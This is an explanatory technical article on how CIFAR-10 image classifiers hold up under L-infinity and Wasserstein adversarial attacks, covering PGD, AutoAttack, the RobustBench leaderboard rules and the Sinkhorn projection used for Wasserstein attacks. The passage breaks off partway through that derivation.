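# Robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers to L-infinity and Wasserstein attacks, and how adversarial training and input preprocessing compare as defences

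## What is measured, and how the two distances differ

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows how a network works can usually make it give a wrong label by altering a photograph slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if it still gives the right label after such alterations. Robustness therefore depends on how the size of an alteration is measured. One common rule limits how much any single pixel value may change (the L-infinity distance). Another limits how much brightness moves across the image and how far (the Wasserstein distance).

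Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 for each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which robustness papers usually divide by 255 to give values from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

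Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%. It also tabulates 98 models with defences against L-infinity attacks, tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard L-infinity test. On average, these models labelled 87.49% of clean images and 53.44% of attacked images correctly. The most robust of them reached 93.6% and 75.28%.

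Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness. When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists within the allowed limits or the attack searched badly, and both cases count as robust. Better attacks therefore lower the measured accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

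A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). In most CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label. The attack is also white-box, meaning that the attacker has the whole model, including its weights and defences. Carlini and colleagues take the white-box assumption from cryptography, where designers do not count on a method staying secret. Athalye and colleagues make an exception for random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each test. What the attacker may do is limited by the perturbation budget ε, the largest distance the attacker may move from the original image.

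### How an attack follows the gradient

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns an image's 3,072 pixel values into ten probabilities, one per class, and returns the class with the highest. Its loss on an image grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker changes only the image, to raise it.

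For this the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. With the whole model in hand, one backward pass through the network yields the full list. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) is about the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. In spite of its name, the method climbs. One round of it looks like this:

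x(t+1) = proj_B [ x(t) + step( ∇ℓ(x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t rounds, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. B is the set of all images within distance ε of the original. The attack starts from the original image or a random image in B and runs for tens or hundreds of rounds.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) defines the step as the move v, of length at most α, that makes vᵀ∇ℓ (the predicted rise in the loss) as large as possible. The best move depends on how one measures length. If length means the largest absolute entry of v, the best move shifts every pixel value by exactly α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If length is Euclidean, the best move is the gradient scaled to length α, so a few values may move a lot and the rest hardly at all.

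After the step, the image may lie outside B. The projection then replaces it with the image inside B that is nearest in Euclidean distance. This is easy to compute for an L-infinity budget. If ε = 0.031 and the steps have moved a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.540, the projection sets it back to 0.531. It treats the other 3,071 values the same way and also keeps every value between 0 and 1.

The pixels share a Wasserstein budget, so projection, which means finding the nearest permitted image, is itself an optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues made this manageable by approximating the solution with projected Sinkhorn iterations. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, write the step and the projection as two separate functions. The budget determines only the projection, so an attacker can pair a Wasserstein projection with whichever step works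 best.

### The two distances

The L-infinity distance between images x and z is the largest change in any single pixel value, max |xᵢ − zᵢ|. An attacker with budget ε may change all 3,072 values independently, each by up to ε. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, no classifier can do better than guessing, because a change of that size can turn any image plain grey.

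The L-infinity distance does not depend on where in the image a change happens. If a photograph shifts one pixel to the right, it looks the same to a person, but some pixel values along sharp edges change by a large amount, so the distance is large. The Wasserstein distance usually stays small when an image shifts or rotates slightly, which Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) count as an advantage in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*.

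To define the Wasserstein distance, think of an image as brightness lying in heaps on a grid, one heap per pixel. The distance is the least total cost of carrying the brightness around until the first image has become the second. In the notation of Wong and colleagues, for two images x and z whose values each add up to 1,

W(x, z) = min ⟨Π, C⟩ over all Π ≥ 0 with Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = z

Π is the transport plan, a table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j. C is the cost matrix, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit from i to j. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of both Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, that cost is the straight-line distance in pixels, so it is 0 for staying put, 1 for a move to a pixel directly beside, above or below, and about 1.41 for a diagonal move. ⟨Π, C⟩ is the total cost, found by multiplying each amount by its cost and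 adding the results.

In the two conditions, 1 stands for a column of ones, so Π1 lists the plan's row totals and Πᵀ1 lists its column totals. The row totals must match the original image, since a pixel can only keep or send out the brightness it had, and the column totals must match the new image. Many plans satisfy both conditions, and the distance is the lowest transport cost among them. In a colour image, brightness moves only within its own channel. Even so, the plan for one channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which makes more than a million entries, and an attack has to process it in every iteration.

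The definition works only for images with equal total brightness. Rescaling every image to a total of 1 before measuring removes this restriction, but it also lets an attacker dim the picture without increasing the distance. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they divided every pixel value by 30, the rescaled distance was zero, but the model misclassified 86% of the test images. Their own definition therefore requires the attacker to keep the total brightness unchanged.

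The phrase "Wasserstein attack" has a second, distribution-level meaning, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses. The attacker must keep the attacked test set as a whole close to the original, but may change some images more than others. The image-level attack moves brightness between pixels, with a separate limit for each image.

### Six pixels

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image of six pixels. Laid out in a single row, the pixel values are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with three white pixels on the left and three black ones on the right. For the Wasserstein distance, the pixel values must sum to 1, so each white pixel gets a value of 1/3.

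Suppose first that the attacker shifts the picture one pixel to the right, to (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The first pixel changes from 1 to 0 and the fourth from 0 to 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. For the Wasserstein distance, one plan moves each pixel's ⅓ of the mass one place to the right, for a total of 3 × ⅓ × 1 = 1. Another leaves the second and third pixels alone and moves the first pixel's ⅓ three places, for a total of ⅓ × 3 = 1. No plan has a smaller total, so the Wasserstein distance is also 1.

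Now suppose the attacker turns every pixel grey, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). No value changes by more than 0.5, so the L-infinity distance is 0.5. But half of the brightness must move from the left side to the right. Each of the three white pixels keeps one sixth of the total brightness, and another sixth moves from it three places to the right, so the Wasserstein distance is 3 × ⅙ × 3 = 1.5.

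| Change to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | L-infinity distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift one pixel right | 1 | 1 |
| Turn every pixel to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The shift is a bigger change than the greying in L-infinity distance but a smaller one in Wasserstein distance. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 could erase the picture by greying it but could not shift it, while a Wasserstein budget of 1 would allow the shift but not the greying.

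### Why equal values of ε are not equal budgets

The gap is just as wide on real CIFAR-10 images. The figures below are a rough illustration, and only their inputs come from the papers. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives the average red, green and blue values of the training images as 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465, or about 0.47 overall. An average image therefore has about 0.47 × 3,072, or 1,450, units of brightness, where one unit is a single colour value at full strength.

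Wu and colleagues set the Wasserstein budget at ε times the image's total brightness. With ε = 0.005, an attack can move about 7 units of brightness by one pixel, or half as many by two pixels. Each unit moved counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the total change to the image is at most about 15. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each of the image's 3,072 colour values change by about 0.031, for a total of up to about 96.

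| | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | Wasserstein, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total change | about 96 | about 15 |
| Largest change to one pixel value | 0.031 | up to 1 |
| Total brightness | may change | must stay the same |

Each budget allows changes that the other rules out. A Wasserstein attacker can move all the brightness of a few bright pixels into their dark neighbours, which an L-infinity attacker limited to 8/255 cannot do. An L-infinity attacker could raise half of the values in each channel by 8/255 and lower the other half by the same amount. This leaves total brightness unchanged but moves about 48 units of it by at least one pixel, which requires a Wasserstein ε of at least 0.033, more than six times the budget of 0.005.

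A statement such as "robust at ε = 0.03" can't be interpreted without knowing which distance ε measures. An L-infinity ε is the largest change in brightness allowed for each pixel value. A Wasserstein ε is a share of the image's brightness multiplied by a distance in pixels; Wong and colleagues interpret a radius of 0.1 as 10% of the brightness moving by one pixel. Wasserstein papers may also calculate the distance differently. Hu and colleagues rescale each colour channel separately and add the three distances, so if 0.5% of the brightness in every channel moves one pixel, they count 0.015 where Wu and colleagues count 0.005.

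The total change to an image is probably a poor common measure for L-infinity and Wasserstein attacks, because the placement of a change matters at least as much as its sum, and the best placement varies from model to model. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that bound only the total change (the ℓ₁ distance). Their budget on CIFAR-10 was 4, less than a twentieth of the 96 that the L-infinity budget permits. One such attack fooled an undefended wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on 96.91% of the images the network had labelled correctly. When they also capped the change to any one value at 8/255, the attack still succeeded on 93.02%. Models differed in how tight a cap the attacks could tolerate, and the differences were larger among adversarially trained models.

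A sounder comparison uses the whole accuracy curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define this curve, ρ(ε), as the share of test images for which the smallest change that produces a wrong label is larger than ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. Wu and colleagues' results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network trace part of such a curve. Wong and colleagues had measured the network's clean accuracy at 94.7%. Under Wu and colleagues' strongest Wasserstein attack, its accuracy was 30.3% at ε = 0.001, 10.5% at 0.002, 5.6% at 0.003, 4.0% at 0.004 and 3.4% at 0.005. Most of the drop happens before 0.001, which the accuracy at 0.005 alone would not show.

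Curves of different models can cross, so which model looks better can depend on the choice of ε. Scionis and colleagues found that varying ε for the Euclidean distance moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reached the same conclusion earlier and recommended curves as the standard tool, though it warned that they take a lot of computation. An L-infinity curve and a Wasserstein curve have different units on the horizontal axis, so they can't be compared by laying one over the other. One can still check whether the same model leads under both distances, or how far a defence raises each curve above that of an undefended model.

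Another option is to match budgets by their effect on one undefended model. Wu and colleagues' network kept about 30% accuracy at a Wasserstein ε of 0.001. One would find the L-infinity ε that leaves the same network at 30%, then test defended models at those two budgets. If the attack for one distance is weak, however, it needs a larger ε to do the same damage, which makes the budgets unequal. A different reference network would probably also give a different pair of budgets.

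Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's designers claimed protection within a certain L-infinity budget, a Wasserstein attack that exceeds that budget does not refute the claim. They still consider such an attack useful to know about, since it may show that the defence has limited value in practice.

### Defences, and how a test can flatter them

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial images generated anew at each step, usually with PGD. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], which means finding the weights θ that give the lowest average loss when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image.

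A preprocessing defence applies a transformation g to the input x before passing it to an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues describe the typical g as one that barely alters a clean image, such as a denoiser meant to remove the attacker's changes.

Gradient masking is a defect that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. For example, if g rounds pixel values, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find the images that fool the model, even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues list some symptoms, including gradient-free attacks beating gradient-based ones and an attack with an unlimited budget still failing on some images.

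An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in an evaluation without one, because existing attacks were tuned on older defences and the same settings may fail on a new one.

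## The standard L-infinity test, from a single gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest L-infinity attack uses the gradient only once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method. It computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y))

where x is the original image, y its label and ℓ the loss, as before. Only the sign of each gradient entry counts, so with a budget of 8/255 the attack moves every pixel value by 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, up or down.

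Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step does so much damage. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 96 × m. Each pixel change is tiny, but all 3,072 move the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by less than 2 × m if the weights are equally large. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost linearly, because this makes them easier to train.

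In their CIFAR-10 test, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The budget was 0.1 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this result is not comparable with results at 8/255.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible change. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it once the pixel values have moved by 8 levels.

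### Many small steps

L-infinity PGD takes smaller steps of the same kind and computes a new gradient before each one:

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ℓ(x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and clip is the L-infinity projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, starting from a random image within the budget.

If a pixel has a value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, the attack may move it anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start might put it at 125.

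| Round | Gradient for this value | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | positive | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | negative | 126 | 126 |

By the third round the other pixel values have moved too, and raising this one no longer helps. The fast gradient sign method can't correct for this. Both attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so a value with a very small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. Values near the ends of the scale have less room to move, so one that starts at 250 can't go above 255.

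An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with the single-step attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

### Why plain PGD can overstate robustness

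Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This gave them some reason to trust PGD, but a flaw shared by all the restarts could also produce similar losses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

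Large steps move PGD quickly but keep it from converging on a maximum of the loss, while small steps may leave it close to where it started. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with very small steps, which did not give better final results. A large number of iterations is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong. The best step size also varied between networks.

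The problem with cross-entropy comes from the way a network computes its probabilities. It first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the ten logits z into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless it is rounded to zero. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the PGD step does not change the image.

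Suppose the correct class has a logit of 6, two others have 4 and 1, and the remaining seven have 0. The correct class has a probability of 0.86, which leaves PGD a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps the order of the classes the same for every image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the computed probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1, and the gradient becomes exactly 0.

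Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, was enough to make the attack work.

Plain PGD still overestimates robustness in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on fast adversarial training, reports that one network has 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

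### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, so the result would not depend on how well a tester tuned them. Each attack runs only on images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The first attack in AutoAttack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once, so the early rounds explore widely. Each move keeps a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path. In a 100-round run, the attack checks its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After halving,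 it returns to the best image found so far and searches more closely around it.

The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3), with the maximum taken over the wrong classes i

The labels π1, π2, π3 and so on list the classes in order of their logits, highest first. The numerator is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Dividing by the gap between the first and third logits keeps the loss the same when every logit is multiplied by the same positive number. If the correct class has a logit of 6 and the next two are 4 and 1, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 when every logit is 100 times larger. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once the prediction is wrong.

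AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack runs nine times, once for each wrong class. A run succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, even if it isn't the target. Targeting a class changes the direction of the search, which lowered the measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 48.41% to 35.93%.

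The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of maximising the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat to find a nearby point on the other side. FAB needs gradients of the logits but not of the cross-entropy loss, and it can work on some networks with gradient masking.

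Square, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps a change if the network's output scores move closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image, where each query is one run of the network. Square is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but gradient masking does not stop it.

Most of Auto-PGD's gain over plain PGD seems to come from the change of loss. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss.

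### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the papers' own code. They used the same attack settings for all 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of these. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The other network, from Qin and colleagues, scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which came from a PGD test that used 180 restarts and far more computation than AutoAttack.

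Of the 49 networks, 31 were tested on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity budgets. AutoAttack lowered the scores of 30 of these, 18 by less than 6 points and 12 by more than 11. The original tests were a little too weak for the 18 networks with smaller drops, but they missed most or a large part of the successful attacks on the other 12.

Five examples show how the attacks complement one another. All figures are percentages at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

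| Defence | Clean | Original paper | All four | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 |
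| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |

The network from Pang and colleagues appears almost perfectly robust when attacked with the cross-entropy loss alone, but an attack using the DLR loss fools it on every image. A second network from the same paper, which added adversarial training, kept 43.48% accuracy. The defence from Xiao and colleagues has an output that jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB achieves nothing against it, and Square does best. The four attacks together reduce the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's network further than any one of them does alone, because they succeed on different images.

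The new scores also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the networks tested at 8/255, Zhang and Xu's had the highest published score, 68.7%, followed by Wang and Zhang's at 66.9%. Their new scores were 36.45% and 26.93%, below the 44.04% of a network that Mądry and colleagues had released years before. The most robust defences were variants of adversarial training. The sample was incomplete because some researchers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model.

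Croce and Hein changed the attacks for randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. They averaged the gradient over 20 runs of the network before each step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct classification. All nine robust accuracies were lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points. The figure for one network by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from about 48% to 9.92%.

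### RobustBench and its admission rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though temporary entries marked as unverified can omit the model. The defence must also meet three technical conditions meant to exclude models that AutoAttack can't measure reliably.

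The first condition is that the model's gradient with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. This rules out defences that round the input to a few levels, because rounding makes the gradient zero and leaves only gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker. A tester can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but the approximation has to suit the defence. Croce and colleagues therefore saw no way to standardise the procedure. They knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that had achieved competitive robustness.

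Randomised models are also excluded. Their gradients are noisy, and averaging over many runs does not always solve the problem. A model may also classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so robust accuracy no longer means quite the same thing.

The last condition excludes models that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Some defences, for example, search for a clean-looking image that resembles the input and classify that instead. Attacking such a model directly requires backpropagating through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.

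A defence can fail these conditions and still be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can help, and that their conditions may discourage research on the defences they exclude. The conditions matter most for input preprocessing, which often involves random noise or a search at test time. Such defences have no leaderboard score, and their published figures depend on attacks that each team designed or chose.

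AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness for models that meet all the conditions. In the clearest case, the defence of Xiao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square 30 times instead of running it once. They have since added a warning of possible gradient masking whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

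The model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software includes one undefended CIFAR-10 network, a wide residual network with 28 layers (WideResNet-28-10). It labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy is 0.00%, meaning that attacks succeeded on every image it had labelled correctly. Any robust accuracy that a defended network keeps at this budget is therefore a gain over ordinary training, provided the attack was strong enough.

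### The test in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

For conventional adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks have found few adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The three networks at the top of an early version of the leaderboard were also tested by their designers with another attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points, for instance from 66.58% to 66.56%.

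A larger gap may exist at the top of the current list. Bunzel's best AutoAttack score, 75.28%, belongs to a network with 93.6% clean accuracy. The list from Croce and colleagues, which appears to give the lowest known accuracy for each model, includes MeanSparse, a 2024 network with 93.60% clean accuracy and 73.10% robust accuracy. These are probably the same network. If so, AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by about two points, enough to put it ahead of a network with 73.71% robust accuracy.

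Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and that a tester can't trade the test's accuracy against computing time. Their alternative starts with a large pool of attacks that each search for the smallest harmful change. An algorithm then builds an ensemble from this pool within a fixed number of queries, repeatedly adding the attack or the extra queries that bring the most improvement per query. On 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a larger image dataset) that they had not used to build the ensembles, the L-infinity version matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten. AutoAttack was better on the other three, so running both would give a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than either alone.

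Computing time is another reason to look for alternatives. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to test a single robust WideResNet-28-10. Four repetitions with different random numbers gave almost identical scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves time by using a quarter of the test images and leaving out FAB, which was much less effective than the other attacks on the networks the paper covers. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that, before running the main attacks, checks a model for signs of gradient masking, including a large gap between the results of white-box attacks and those of attacks without access to the model's internals.

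These standard attacks do not replace attacks designed for a particular defence, which take expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do that work by requiring them to produce 1,000 altered images that break a published defence within a given budget.

AutoAttack is too strong to distinguish between undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead, because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10%.

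It is unclear how actively new models are being added to the leaderboard. The RobustBench website describes it as up to date and as the maintained successor to an earlier AutoAttack leaderboard. But the newest papers in the software's CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity attacks are from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

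## The first Wasserstein attack on CIFAR-10

Clipping each pixel value separately enforces an L-infinity budget, but not a Wasserstein budget, because a Wasserstein budget limits the total change across all pixels. In 2019, Wong and colleagues proposed using a Wasserstein budget for attacks on images and gave a way to run PGD within it.

### Why the projection is hard

Let x be the original image, w the image after a PGD step, and z the image that the projection should return. With each image rescaled to a total of 1, the projection is the solution of

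minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z ≥ 0 and Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε

Since z is permitted only if some transport plan Π turns x into z at a transport cost of at most ε, the solver has to find a plan as well as z. For each channel of an image with n pixels, the plan has n² entries, which comes to about 3.1 million for the three channels of a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling the image's width and height makes the plan 16 times larger.

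General-purpose solvers can handle problems of this form, but they are slow at this size, and PGD needs a new projection after every step. An attack with up to 400 steps on each of 10,000 test images may need four million projections.

### Adding an entropy term

Wong and colleagues solve a slightly different problem, which is much easier:

minimise (λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, under the same constraints

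The new term is the negative of the plan's entropy. It is lowest when the plan spreads brightness evenly over many entries, so it favours blurry plans over sharp ones. The constant λ controls the balance between the two terms, and a larger λ brings the answer closer to the true projection. The attack used λ = 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

The constraints have not changed, so the solution still has a plan with transport cost at most ε, and z lies within the budget. However, because of the approximation, z may not be the permitted image nearest to w.

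With the entropy term, the problem has exactly one best plan, and a standard technique gives its form. Each constraint receives a multiplier, also called a dual variable: αᵢ for the row total of pixel i, βⱼ for the column total of pixel j, and ψ ≥ 0 for the limit on the cost. Setting the derivatives with respect to Πᵢⱼ and zⱼ to zero yields

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ

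About 6,000 multipliers therefore determine all three million entries. The best multipliers are those that maximise the dual function

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖²/(2λ) − ψε + αᵀx + βᵀw − Σ Πᵢⱼ

where Πᵢⱼ stands for the expression above. This function is concave, which means it has no false peaks. The algorithm updates α, then β, then ψ, and repeats until g barely changes.

### What each update corrects

The update for α fixes the row totals. The derivative of g with respect to αᵢ is zero when row i of the plan adds up to xᵢ, which gives

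αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1)

In words, if the plan sends out only half the brightness that pixel i had, the update doubles every entry in that row.

The update for β makes the brightness arriving at pixel j equal to zⱼ. This is harder, because zⱼ itself depends on βⱼ. Writing s for Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1), the condition is

s · exp(βⱼ) = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ

The unknown βⱼ appears both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. The Lambert W function can. It is the inverse of t·eᵗ, so that W(2e²) = 2, for example. Substituting t = λwⱼ − βⱼ turns the condition into t·eᵗ = λs·exp(λwⱼ), and therefore

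βⱼ = λwⱼ − W(λs · exp(λwⱼ))

If too much brightness arrives at pixel j, βⱼ falls. This shrinks column j of the plan and raises zⱼ until the column's sum equals zⱼ.

The update for ψ corrects the cost. One can think of ψ as a price on distance, since a higher ψ shrinks every entry that moves brightness and shrinks long moves the most. No formula gives the best ψ directly, so the algorithm takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of g to estimate where the maximum lies:

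ψ ← ψ + t · (⟨Π, C⟩ − ε) / Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

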